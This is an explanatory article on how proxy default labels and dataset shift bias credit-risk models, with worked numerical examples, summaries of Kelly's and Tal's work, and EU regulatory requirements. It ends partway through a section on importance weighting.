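# Dataset shift and measurement-induced bias when training labels are proxies

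## Features, recorded labels and the quantity a lender wants to predict

Dataset shift and measurement-induced bias can both make a predictive model perform worse in use than in testing. Dataset shift is a difference between the training data and the cases to which people later apply the model. For example, a lender may train a model on salaried borrowers and then use it to lend to the self-employed, or a recession may change who repays. Measurement-induced bias arises when the outcomes recorded in the training data differ systematically from the outcome the model's users care about, so the model reproduces that difference in its predictions. This can happen even if the population stays the same.

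The usual terms, covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift, were developed to describe changing populations. It is debatable how far they also cover outcomes that are recorded inaccurately. Consumer credit is a good test case because the event lenders record as "default" is only a proxy for the loss they want to predict.

### How a lender builds a credit score

A credit-scoring model turns facts about a borrower into a number that expresses credit risk, the risk that the borrower will not repay a loan as agreed. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) dates the practice to the late 1950s, when large retail stores and finance companies began using it.

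The builder first collects a sample of past accounts that broadly represents the accounts whose performance the model will predict. For each account, the features are facts known at the start, such as existing debts, earlier late payments and the length of the borrower's credit history, and the label is the outcome that followed. Lenders call an account in good standing a "good" and a default a "bad". Bads are scarce, so builders often over-sample risky accounts, and a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 bads.

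Next comes the fitting. The usual method is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of default as a weighted sum of the features:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the features, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights b that best match the outcomes in the sample. A typical model has eight to fifteen features. The builder then tests the model on a hold-out sample, which is part of the original data not used in the fitting, and rescales the model's output into a score. Each lender sets its own cut-off for accepting applicants and decides what interest rate to charge at each score level.

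The Federal Reserve also built its own model for the study. It took the credit records of 301,536 people as they stood on June 30, 2003, and looked up the same people again on December 31, 2004. All 312 candidate features came from the first date, and the labels came from the 18 months between the two dates. Those months were the outcome window, the period during which a default counts, so a borrower who first fell behind in month 19 would have been labeled good. The final estimation used the 200,437 people who had a scorable record and a clearly good or clearly bad outcome.

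### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

The calculations from here on use an invented lender whose applicants fall into two bands. Band A is the 70% of applicants who have a salary, and 5% of this band will fail to repay. Band B is the 30% who have irregular incomes, and 15% of this band will fail to repay. The band is the only feature, X. We assume for now that the lender accepts every applicant.

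A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of feature and outcome. This lender has four combinations:

- band A and fails: 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%
- band A and repays: 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%
- band B and fails: 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%
- band B and repays: 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%

A marginal distribution describes one variable and ignores the other. The marginal distribution of the bands is 70% and 30%, and adding the failures in the two bands gives a marginal failure rate of 8%. A conditional distribution describes one variable among cases where the other has a given value. The probability of failure given band B is 15%, whereas the probability of band B given failure is 4.5 / 8, or about 56%.

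In symbols, p(x,y) is the joint distribution, p(x) and p(y) are the marginals, and p(y|x) is the distribution of the outcome given the features. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

A scoring model estimates p(y|x). The three standard kinds of dataset shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays put.

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes supervised learning as judging a model by its performance on new data from the same process that generated the training data. A random split of one dataset meets that condition because both halves come from the same p(x,y). The average error on the held-out half therefore estimates the model's error only on further cases from that distribution. If band B grew to 60% of applicants, 11% of borrowers would fail instead of 8%, and this increase could not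 be detected from any held-out sample of the old mix.

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) suspected that the condition fails more often than it holds in practice. His evidence included 92,258 personal loans with a 24-month term, which a large British bank had granted between 1993 and 1997. He built a rule on data from just before the period and left it unchanged, and its error rate rose over time. The wait for outcomes added to the problem, because a borrower can default at any time but a lender knows for certain that someone is a good payer only when the term ends. To collect 5,000 customers with settled outcomes, the bank would have had to wait two years after accepting the last of them, and by then it was dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer. At about that point, an elaborate tree model lost its advantage over a simple linear one.

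Hand attributed the deterioration to changes in the bank's customers, because the rule itself had stayed fixed. That is probably right, but a fixed rule shows only that something in the data changed, and the data include labels as well as customers. A change in how the bank classified bad loans could also have contributed to the deterioration.

### Ranking and calibration

Model builders test two properties that are easy to confuse. One is ranking, the ability to put riskier cases above safer ones. They usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, counting a tie as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

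A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten loans with a predicted risk of 10% should default. Halving every probability a calibrated model predicts would destroy its calibration without changing its AUROC.

A credit model can keep ranking borrowers about equally well while its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on 2013 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and applied them to its 2016 loans. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, hardly changed, ranging from 0.61 to 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and from 0.62 to 0.66 on 2016 loans. But the recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities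 were off by seven to eight percentage points on average. A reviewer who checked only AUROC would have missed this error and approved the models.

The rise in defaults may reflect a real change among borrowers, a difference in which loans had reached a final outcome, or both. The public dataset includes only loans that had reached one, and it lacks the dates needed to check whether this restriction affected the two years differently.

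### The target quantity and the recorded label

For a lender, "the outcome" can mean two things. The target quantity, written Y*, is what the user of the model wants to know, which here is whether the borrower will fail to repay the loan. The recorded label, written Y, is the value stored in the data and used for training. A proxy label is a recorded label that stands in for a target quantity it does not equal.

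The invented lender's label is "90 days in arrears within 12 months". A borrower who pays for 13 months and then stops for good has Y* = 1 and Y = 0. A seasonal worker who falls three months behind over the winter and catches up in spring has Y* = 0 and Y = 1. The lender applied its definition correctly in both cases.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes how evaluators in applied work who cannot observe Y* often test a model against a reasonable proxy as though it were Y*. They then risk approving a model that is accurate about the proxy and wrong about the target. In one of Coston's examples, a British welfare ministry wanted to find fraudulent claims but used as its label whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

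If the target variable is poor, more data only make the model better at capturing the flawed target, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. The chapter treats the target variable as a construct that somebody has to measure, and includes loan default among its examples because default looks more clear-cut than it is.

The link between the two variables is the error process, P(Y|Y*,X): the probability of each recorded label given the target quantity and the features. When both variables take only the values 0 and 1, two numbers describe it for each kind of borrower:

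- the true positive rate, P(Y=1 | Y*=1, X), which is the share of real failures that the label marks as defaults
- the false positive rate, P(Y=1 | Y*=0, X), which is the share of good payers that the label wrongly marks as defaults

The same two terms commonly describe a model's yes-or-no predictions. Here they describe the label, before anyone has trained a model.

Suppose that the invented lender's label catches 60% of failures in band A and 80% in band B, and that it wrongly marks 1% of good payers in band A and 10% in band B. The gap between the bands is plausible, since people with irregular incomes more often fall behind for a while and then recover. The recorded default rate in a band is the sum of the failures that the label catches and the good payers that it wrongly marks:

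P(Y=1|X) = TPR × P(Y*=1|X) + FPR × P(Y*=0|X)

Band A: 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0300 + 0.0095 = 3.95%

Band B: 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.1200 + 0.0850 = 20.5%

Band B is really three times as risky as band A. In the lender's records it is 5.2 times as risky. Counts for 100,000 borrowers show where the difference comes from:

| | Band A | Band B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
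| Will fail to repay | 3,500 | 4,500 | 8,000 |
| Failures with a default label | 2,100 | 3,600 | 5,700 |
| Good payers with a default label | 665 | 2,550 | 3,215 |
| All default labels | 2,765 | 6,150 | 8,915 |

Most of the distortion comes from the good payers in band B. The false positive rate is 10% and the true positive rate is 80%, but there are 25,500 good payers and only 4,500 true defaulters. As a result, 41% of the band's recorded defaulters will in fact repay. The problem is hard to detect from the overall default rate, which is 8.9% as recorded and 8% in reality, because the label misses defaults and adds false ones in similar numbers.

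The formula follows a standard model of label error. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the error rates do not vary with the features, though they may vary with the decision taken about a person. Under that restriction, band B would have the same error rates as band A. Its recorded default rate would then be 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85 = 9.85%, and the ratio between the bands would shrink from 3 to 2.5. Hand derived a similar effect for the simplest case, in which a small, equal share of each class is mislabelled and the errors pull the apparent odds towards even. In the invented example, the gap widens because the error rates differ between the bands.

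With enough data, a model trained on these labels will predict 3.95% for band A and 20.5% for band B, and a held-out sample with the same kind of label will confirm both figures. The model is perfectly calibrated against Y, but relative to Y* it understates the risk in band A by about a fifth and overstates it in band B by more than a third. A lender that sets interest rates from these probabilities will therefore misprice loans to both groups. Testing against the recorded label also inflates AUROC, which is 0.71 for that label and 0.64 for actual failure to repay, even though the model ranks B above A in both tests.

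In this example, the training data, the test data and the future applicants all come from one population, so there is no dataset shift. The whole error comes from the difference between P(Y|X) and P(Y*|X), which is the measurement-induced bias.

In *Loss Given Default Prediction Under Measurement-Induced Mixture Distributions*, Marin (2025) modelled the share of a company's debts that creditors lose when it goes bankrupt. Only 126 of the 1,218 bankruptcies had a recovery figure documented by a court. For the other 89.7%, the label was an estimate from the company's pre-bankruptcy balance sheet. Marin argues that the standard framework for dataset shift assumes differences between populations, whereas these differences come from measurement. But losses were close to 100% in the documented cases, against about 8% in the estimates, so the two groups also differ in the companies they contain.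 It is therefore hard to tell how much of a model's error comes from which companies are in the data and how much from what the labels record.

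## How to define the target and trace how the default label was made

Before anyone trains a credit model, somebody has to define the target quantity in writing, specifying the people, the event, the period and the decision that the prediction will serve. For the invented lender, the target might be "whether an applicant who borrows €5,000 over 36 months will fail to repay it in full, for use in accepting applicants and setting interest rates". Somebody then has to list every rule that turned a borrower's payments into the stored label. These rules are often spread across, for example, a policy document, a billing system and the habits of a collections department, and the person who trains the model may receive only a column of zeros and ones.

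### The choices inside a default label

A definition of default can hold many rules. Hand reports a pair of definitions that Lewis, a writer on credit scoring, gave for revolving credit such as a credit card. A good account meets all four of these conditions:

- it has been on the books for at least 10 months
- it shows activity in 6 of the most recent 10 months
- it shows purchases of more than $50 in at least 3 of the past 24 months
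- it has been 30 days delinquent (behind with payments) no more than once in the past 24 months

A bad account meets any one of these:

- it has been delinquent for 90 days or more at any time, with an undisputed balance of at least $50
- it has been delinquent for 60 days three times in the past 12 months, with an undisputed balance of at least $50 each time
- its holder went "bankrupt while the account was open"

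A customer who always pays on time but rarely uses the card is neither good nor bad under these rules. Lewis's "good" therefore means profitable as well as safe. Hand objects that people impose such thresholds on continuous quantities and may later wish they had chosen others. By then they often can't relabel the old accounts because they haven't kept the underlying balances and payment dates.

The *arrears threshold* is the most visible choice. *Tackling change and uncertainty in credit scoring* (Kelly, 1998), a doctoral thesis that used data from the British bank Abbey National, describes a typical rule for personal loans. The rule labelled customers bad if they had ever been three months in arrears, or if they were two months in arrears at a cut-off date, usually 14 to 18 months into the loan. It labelled them good if they had never been more than one month in arrears. Kelly saw no strong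 reason to prefer three months to two or four. A lower threshold identifies failures earlier but also labels more customers as bad who will recover.

The invented lender's *outcome window* is 12 months, but a borrower must be 90 days behind by the end of month 12 to count as a default, so the first missed payment has to fall in about the first nine months. A longer window catches more defaults, but the lender has to wait longer for its training data. *Credit Scores* (2024) uses a window of eight quarters and says that conventional American scores target delinquency of 90 or more days within that time.

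A *materiality limit* keeps trivial debts from counting as defaults. Kelly found accounts that had gone straight from perfect payment to "written off". Probably the final instalment was slightly larger than the earlier ones, the customer paid the usual amount, and the system wrote off the account because a few pounds stayed unpaid. There were 203 such accounts in a sample with fewer than 1,300 write-offs, so a model trained to predict write-offs would have learned partly from people who had overlooked a few pounds.

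*Cured accounts* belong to borrowers who fell behind and then caught up. A rule based on whether an account was ever bad labels them bad permanently, whereas a rule based on their status at a cut-off date lets them return to good. *Indeterminate accounts* fall between the definitions of good and bad, and lenders often leave them out of the analysis, which changes the predicted probabilities. If 8 of 100 borrowers are bad, 10 are indeterminate and 82 are good, the bad rate is 8% among all borrowers, but 8.9% (8 of 90) in training data that excludes the indeterminate accounts. Leaving these borderline cases out of the test data also makes the test easier than real use, because future applicants will include them.

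*Unfinished loans* also need a rule, because their outcomes are not yet settled. Kelly's first dataset covered loans from 1992, with at most 35 months of payment history. He deleted one- and two-year loans that were still open at the end of that period, assuming that most of the customers had extended them. He acknowledged that some may have been in serious difficulty and still trying to pay. Early repayment raises a related problem. *Estimation and Inference for the $\tau$-Quantile of Heterogeneous Individual-Specific Coefficient* (2026) studies mortgages from the American company Freddie Mac and counts serious delinquency only if it was recorded before the borrower paid off the loan or the observation period ended. The paper distinguishes this outcome from the default probability that would have applied without early repayment. It also does not treat a missing delinquency record as a zero,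 since that would count borrowers with missing data as good payers.

Finally, the label can cover *one account or all of a borrower's accounts*. The Federal Reserve's 2007 study used a person-level "performance" variable, which counted someone as bad for being 90 days or more late on one or more accounts, for a public record item such as a bankruptcy, or for a new account with a collection agency. A person who repaid a car loan perfectly could therefore count as bad because of an unpaid bill elsewhere. That may be useful for a general credit score, but a lender interested in its own loan needs to know how often the person-level label differs from the outcome on that loan.

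Tracing these rules shows where the errors in a label come from. In the invented lender's data, the label missed 2,300 real failures and wrongly marked 3,215 good payers. Suppose that a review of the files finds these causes:

| Cause | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, but stopped paying after month 12 | 1,050 | 550 |
| Failed, but stopped paying in months 10 to 12 | 250 | 230 |
| Failed, but a restructured loan had reset the arrears to zero | 100 | 120 |
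| Repaid, after being 90 days behind | 525 | 2,390 |
| Repaid, but owed a small or disputed sum for 90 days | 140 | 160 |

Many builders would first try a longer window, which recovers failures in the top two rows. But it still labels the 2,390 people in band B who caught up as defaults, and it may add more of them. If the lender instead reclassified all cured accounts as good, the recorded default rate would fall to 3.2% in band A and 12.5% in band B. Band B would then look 3.9 times as risky as band A, compared with 5.2 times under the old label and 3 times in reality. But both rates would be too low because the label would still miss the late failures.

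### What happened when Kelly changed the definition

Kelly tested how much these choices matter. He measured ranking with the Gini coefficient, which rescales AUROC so that random scoring gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1:

Gini = 2 × AUROC − 1

The invented lender's AUROC of 0.71, for example, is a Gini of 0.42.

Kelly's first experiment adjusted the default threshold for the length of the loan. Three missed payments are a quarter of the payments on a one-year loan but only a twentieth of those on a five-year loan, so he considered the first borrower a serious defaulter and the second perhaps just forgetful. He therefore tried a threshold of one month of arrears for each year of the term, except that one-year loans needed two months. He fitted a separate logistic regression for each loan length under each rule.

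| Loan term | Bad, three-month rule | Gini | Bad, scaled rule | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.9% | 0.415 | 13.3% | 0.419 |
| 24 months | 13.2% | 0.344 | 20.2% | 0.349 |
| 36 months | 18.4% | 0.346 | 18.4% | 0.346 |
| 48 months | 23.0% | 0.307 | 18.5% | 0.288 |
| 60 months | 24.3% | 0.245 | 17.3% | 0.245 |

The bad rates are high because the sample deliberately kept only some of the customers who paid well. In the full set of 53,799 loans, about 8% had reached three months of arrears. The sample still shows that the choice of rule strongly affects how risky long loans appear. Under the three-month rule, five-year loans look three times as bad as one-year loans; under the scaled rule, they look only slightly worse. The Gini coefficients barely change, however, so a reviewer who looked only at ranking within each loan length would have had no reason to prefer either rule.

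Some of that apparent risk is real, because a longer loan gives a borrower more time to fail. But arrears are a rough guide to losses. Kelly noted that a customer who misses payments, pays the penalties and clears the debt may be very profitable. He proposed measuring the amount still owed at the end of the term as a share of the total interest. At 12% interest, £200 outstanding on a one-year loan of £750 is 222% of the interest, so the bank has not recovered its capital. The same £200 on a one-year loan of £5,000 is 33% of the interest. The results depended heavily on the cut-off chosen for this measure. The Gini coefficient was 0.568 with a cut-off of 0.2 and 0.313 with a cut-off of 0.5.

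The largest experiment used 7,956 current accounts. Under the bank's definition, which Kelly altered slightly for confidentiality, an account was bad if it was more than £500 over its overdraft limit, if it was more than £100 over the limit and its balance had never risen above zero that month, or if the money paid in was less than 10% of the month-end balance. Kelly varied the four numbers in this definition within ranges that bankers would find sensible. This produced 5,880 definitions, and he built and tested a logistic model for each one.

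The bank's own definition gave a Gini of 0.409. The average was 0.498 and the highest was 0.65. Four of the definitions show the pattern:

| | Original | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess that is enough by itself | £500 | £400 | £200 | £600 |
| Excess that counts with a low balance | £100 | £150 | £100 | £400 |
| Highest balance that counts as low | £0 | −£50 | £150 | £0 |
| Minimum ratio of money paid in to balance | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
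| Accounts labeled bad | 12.3% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Original bads that are still bad | 100% | 83% | 100% | 62% |
| Gini | 0.409 | 0.464 | 0.360 | 0.612 |

Kelly called the fourth definition an enormous improvement. He argued that there is no definitive notion of a bad account, so a bank that finds several definitions equally acceptable should use the one it can predict best. That is reasonable if the bank really is indifferent. But the fourth definition reclassifies as good 38% of the accounts the bank used to call bad, and the Gini does not measure whether the bank loses money on them. Much of the gain probably comes from the bad class being smaller and more extreme, which makes it easier to separate from the rest. Kelly noted that the Gini rises as the bad class shrinks.

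He also suggested, more cautiously, that the bank limit how far a new definition may depart from the old one. When at least 85% of the original bads had to remain bad, the Gini ranged only from 0.371 to 0.448, so most of the apparent improvement had depended on changing who counted as bad.

An experiment suggests that people move towards predictable labels without being told to. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, asked 48 people with some training in machine learning to choose a proxy for whether the pandemic had harmed students' grades or mental health. Participants could choose from 55 candidates, each based on one survey answer or a combination of two, and the software quickly showed how well a model could predict each candidate. Without recommendations, they started with relevant proxies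 and moved towards better-predicted ones. When the software also displayed an estimate of relevance, they chose proxies that were more relevant and harder to predict.

A language model estimated relevance by comparing descriptions, but the pattern held when the researchers used the participants' own judgments instead. The exercise lasted only an hour, so the size of the effect may be different in a bank. The temptation to favor performance over relevance is surely the same there, since every modeling tool reports performance and hardly any reports relevance.

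### Leaving the definition open

Kelly also built models that let the lender choose the definition after training. Let A be the worst arrears a borrower reaches, in months. An ordinary scorecard fixes the threshold at three and estimates P(A ≥ 3 | X). What Kelly called a global model estimates the whole distribution of A for each kind of borrower, so that the lender can calculate the probability for any threshold t:

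P(A ≥ t | X) = 1 − P(A < t | X)

His simplest version used nearest neighbors. For each new applicant, the program finds the most similar past borrowers and counts how many reached the threshold. If 12 out of 100 similar borrowers reached two months of arrears, 7 reached three and 5 reached four, the estimates are 12%, 7% and 5%. The lender can switch thresholds without refitting anything if it stored how many months borrowers were in arrears rather than only whether they defaulted.

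Kelly found that this flexibility was not essential on his own credit data. For two-year loans, models built on definitions that set the limit at 70% and 80% of the interest outstanding gave nearly the same probabilities. For current accounts, he first defined an undesirable customer as one with a debit turnover below £600, then raised the limit to £1,600. The probabilities changed a great deal, but the customers' ranking hardly did, so moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95 gave almost the same classifications. The global model was clearly necessary only for simulated data and a set of engineering measurements.

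This is reassuring for a lender that only accepts or refuses applicants, but less so for one that sets prices from the probabilities, because a new cut-off does not recalibrate them. Global models also suit definitions based on a single quantity, and Kelly could not easily extend them to rules that combine several, like those for the current accounts.

### Three questions about a label

All these choices concern what happened to real borrowers. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that even a perfect record of what happened may differ from what a decision-maker wants to know. He recommends asking three questions:

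1. What do the labels in the actual data reflect?
2. What are they intended to reflect?
3. How does that intended variable differ from the target as its users define it?

According to Tal, machine learning researchers often ask the first two questions but seldom ask the third. His main example comes from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. A neural network predicted it well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But another algorithm, trained on the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it could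 have turned away asthma patients who needed hospital care to survive.

There is no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. The doctors wanted to know the risk of death if every patient received the same care, and the records showed deaths under the care that each patient actually got. Tal calls this difference *target specification bias*. It is the first gap in a chain that runs from the target to the data:

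| Gap | Tal's term | Hospital example | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the target and the intended label | Target specification bias | Death under equal care, compared with death under the care given | Failure to repay under standard terms, compared with failure under the terms given |
| Between the intended label and the actual label | Label bias | A test misses a disease that is present | A 12-month window misses a failure in month 20 |
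| Between the event and the data entry | Data acquisition error | A clerk enters a positive test as negative | A system enters a payment against the wrong account |

Tal writes about healthcare, so the lending column is an extension. Kelly's thesis includes a mild, real example of the last kind of gap. His bank billed customers every four weeks but calculated arrears by calendar month, so some accounts appeared to fall two months further behind at once.

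The three gaps need different remedies. A lender can reduce acquisition error by checking its records, and label bias by improving its definition or waiting longer for outcomes. Neither step removes target specification bias, because we can't observe how a patient would have fared under care they did not receive and can only infer it from other evidence. When the target is defined this way, the error process P(Y|Y*,X) combines all three gaps.

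Tal borrows his solution from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a cesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and include that uncertainty when they calibrate other clocks against it. Tal thinks model builders should likewise report accuracy relative to the target, allowing for the difference between the target and the label.

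Tal rejects the objection that a model is accurate if it predicts actual outcomes well, because he thinks it confuses the intended label with the target. He is right about the pneumonia model, whose users would have changed the treatment that kept the recorded risk low. His claim that decision-makers *typically* want a hypothetical quantity, such as the risk under different treatment, is harder to establish, because what they want depends on the decision. A hospital forecasting next month's deaths under its present practices, for example, needs the actual death rate.

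Tal also uses "proxy" more narrowly than it was defined earlier. He reserves it for a label of a different kind from the target, such as healthcare costs used in place of illness. Under the broader definition, recorded death is a proxy label too.

### Default under standard terms

Lending is a close parallel to the pneumonia case, because the interest rate, the credit limit and the lender's response to a missed payment can all affect whether a borrower defaults. A higher rate means larger instalments, which are harder to pay, while an early phone call may help a borrower to catch up. In *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, Hand (2004) makes the similar point that a lender who identifies an existing customer as risky will usually take remedial action in the hope of changing the outcome. The number of defaults will then differ from the prediction even if the prediction was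 good.

Let T stand for the terms and treatment that a borrower received. The failure rate in the data is an average over them:

P(Y*=1|X) = Σₜ P(T=t|X) × P(Y*=1|X,T=t)

Suppose the invented lender phoned 60% of its band B borrowers as soon as they looked likely to miss a payment, and 11% of those it phoned failed to repay. Of the 40% it did not phone, 21% failed to repay. The overall rate is 0.60 × 11% + 0.40 × 21% = 15%, the figure used for band B so far. That figure would be too low if the lender stopped making the calls.

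The size of the underestimate depends on how the lender chose whom to phone. If it chose at random, the failure rate without calls would be about 21%. If it phoned the borrowers in the most trouble, the rate would be higher still, because those borrowers would have failed more often than the rest. The lender cannot tell which is true from the stored outcomes alone. It needs a record of the terms and treatment each borrower received, and preferably some cases in which it varied them at random. Hand suggests giving one random sample of customers one action and another sample the other.

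The lender should therefore decide which default risk it wants to predict. To compare new applicants fairly, it probably wants the risk under standard terms. To set a price, it wants the risk at the price it plans to offer. To set aside money for losses on existing loans, it wants the risk under its actual practices, including its calls to borrowers. A single column of past defaults may be a reasonable label for only one of these three targets.

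### What European law requires

Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation already defines default for European banks. A borrower is in default if the borrower is more than 90 days past due on a material debt, or if the bank considers the borrower unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes a step such as seizing collateral. Signs that payment is unlikely include bankruptcy and a restructuring that reduces what the borrower owes.

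Under the other rules, a retail customer's overdue sum is material when it exceeds both an absolute limit, which national supervisors may set no higher than €100, and a relative limit, normally 1% of the total owed. The sum has to stay above both limits for more than 90 days in a row. Default normally covers all of a borrower's debts to the bank, but for retail lending the bank may apply it to each loan separately. Under guidelines that the European Banking Authority issued in 2016, the bank must keep treating a debt as in default for at least three months after the borrower recovers.

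Unlike this definition, the invented lender's label has no "unlikely to pay" test, so it misses a borrower who goes bankrupt after 60 days of arrears. It also has no materiality limit. Adopting the legal definition would fix both problems, but the label would still not match the target. The regulation is meant to determine how much capital banks must hold, and for that purpose it defines the probability of default over one year, whereas the lender wants to know the probability over 36 months.

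Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data in ways suited to the system's purpose. Among other things, they must formulate their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The article also covers labeling and possible biases, and requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete.

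Because a lender must state its assumptions, it has to explain what the label is supposed to represent, and a reviewer can then challenge that explanation. This wording does not require the label to equal the lender's target.

Annex III of the Act classifies systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law came into force on July 27, 2026, the law firm Cooley reports.

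### A record to fill in

The following record covers the target, the label and the steps between them. The middle column gives the invented lender's answers.

| Question | Invented lender | Your model |
|---|---|---|
| What decision will the prediction serve? | Accepting applicants and setting interest rates | |
| What is the target quantity? | Failure to repay in full a loan of €5,000 over 36 months | |
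| Under what terms and treatment? | Standard rate, no early phone calls | |
| What is the recorded label? | 90 days in arrears within 12 months | |
| What is the latest first missed payment that can count? | About month nine | |
| What is the smallest debt that counts? | No minimum | |
| What happens to cured accounts? | They stay labeled as defaults | |
| Which accounts are indeterminate, and are they in the data? | None; every other account is good | |
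| How does the label treat early repayment and restructuring? | Early repayment is good; restructuring resets arrears to zero | |
| Does the label cover one account or all of them? | This loan only | |
| Who has no label? | Nobody, while the lender accepts every applicant | |
| Which system or person assigns the label, and when did the rule last change? | Billing system; no change during the sample period | |
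| What recording errors are known? | Some disputed sums count as arrears | |
| What raw data does the lender keep? | Monthly balances, arrears, interest rate and contacts with the borrower | |
| Where do label and target probably differ, and for whom? | Late failures in both bands; temporary arrears, mainly in band B | |
| What evidence shows how large the difference is? | A review of the files | |
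| Who completed this record, and on what date? | | |

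## How to recognise and correct covariate, prior and concept shift

Suppose for now that the default label marks every borrower who will fail to repay and nobody else. The invented lender's true failure rates are then 5% in band A, 15% in band B and 8% overall. A model trained on these labels can still give wrong probabilities if future applicants differ from past ones, and the right correction depends on what has changed.

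### Definitions, and which way the cause runs

When Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reviewed the field in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, they found that researchers used the same names for different things. Most defined covariate shift as a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) alone, but one paper defined it as a change in p(y|x). They proposed these definitions:

- *dataset shift*: the joint distribution p(x,y) differs between training and use
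- *covariate shift*: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same
- *prior probability shift*: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same
- *concept shift*: p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same, or p(x|y) changes and p(y) stays the same

The definitions also depend on whether the features determine the label or the label determines the features. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call these X→Y and Y→X problems, respectively. Their example of an X→Y problem is credit card fraud, where a user's behavior determines whether there is fraud. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is a Y→X problem, because the disease causes the symptoms. By their definitions, covariate shift occurs only in X→Y problems and prior probability shift only in Y→X problems. Concept shift can occur in both, with the first version above applying to X→Y problems and the second to Y→X problems.

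The causal direction matters because it suggests which part of the distribution will stay stable. A flu epidemic makes flu more common but doesn't change its symptoms, so p(x|y) stays the same. But a patient with a fever is now more likely to have flu, so p(y|x) rises. Prior probability shift therefore changes p(y|x) too, though a model builder can calculate the change.

Lending does not fit neatly into either group. Low income may cause default, but earlier late payments are more like a symptom of the same trouble that leads to default. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, treat lending as an X→Y problem, in which a borrower's circumstances determine the outcome. This would mean that prior probability shift could never occur in credit scoring, which seems too strict. Asking which conditional distribution has stayed the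 same is more useful than settling the direction of cause.

Covariate shift can be hard to tell from concept shift. Qian and colleagues give rising wages as an example of covariate shift, since an old model that relies on income may slowly fail as incomes grow. But if prices have risen too, a borrower who earns €2,000 a month is poorer than one who earned the same amount before, and probably riskier. In that case p(y|x) has changed, so this is concept shift.

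Amos Storkey's 2009 chapter *When Training and Test Sets Are Different* lists covariate shift and prior probability shift as types of dataset shift, but not concept shift. He also lists sample selection bias, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider a cause of shift rather than a type of it. Two more of his categories are imbalanced data, where a builder deliberately discards some cases from the common class, and source component shift, where the data come from several sources whose proportions change. For example, a lender may find customers through branches and a website, and the website's share may grow. If the model has no feature for the source, p(x) and p(y|x) can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such double changes impossible to solve at the time, although a lender with enough new outcomes can retrain.

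Suppose that the invented lender's overall failure rate rises from 8% to 11%. Any of the three shifts could be responsible:

| | Before | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band B's share of applicants | 30% | 60% | 30.9% | 30% |
| Failure rate in band A | 5% | 5% | 7.0% | 5% |
| Failure rate in band B | 15% | 15% | 20.1% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | 8% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

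The last column is only one of many concept shifts that would produce 11%. The lender could recognize the covariate shift as soon as the new applications arrived, because band B's share would have doubled. It could hardly use that share to tell the prior shift from the concept shift, because the share differs by 0.9 percentage points between them and its standard error with 10,000 applications is about half a point. To separate those two, the lender has to wait for repayment outcomes and look at them within each band.

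### Covariate shift and importance weighting

According to Hand, changes in marketing and advertising are among the most important reasons a lender's applicants change. Suppose the invented lender starts advertising to freelancers, and band B grows from 30% to 50% of applicants. If the failure rate within each band doesn't change, the overall rate rises from 8% to 10% (0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 15%). The model's predictions of 5% and 15% are still correct, but the lender has to update anything it calculated from the old mix, such as its expected losses or the model's average error.

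It can do this with old data by *importance weighting*, which gives each past case a weight equal to the ratio of the new share to the old:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

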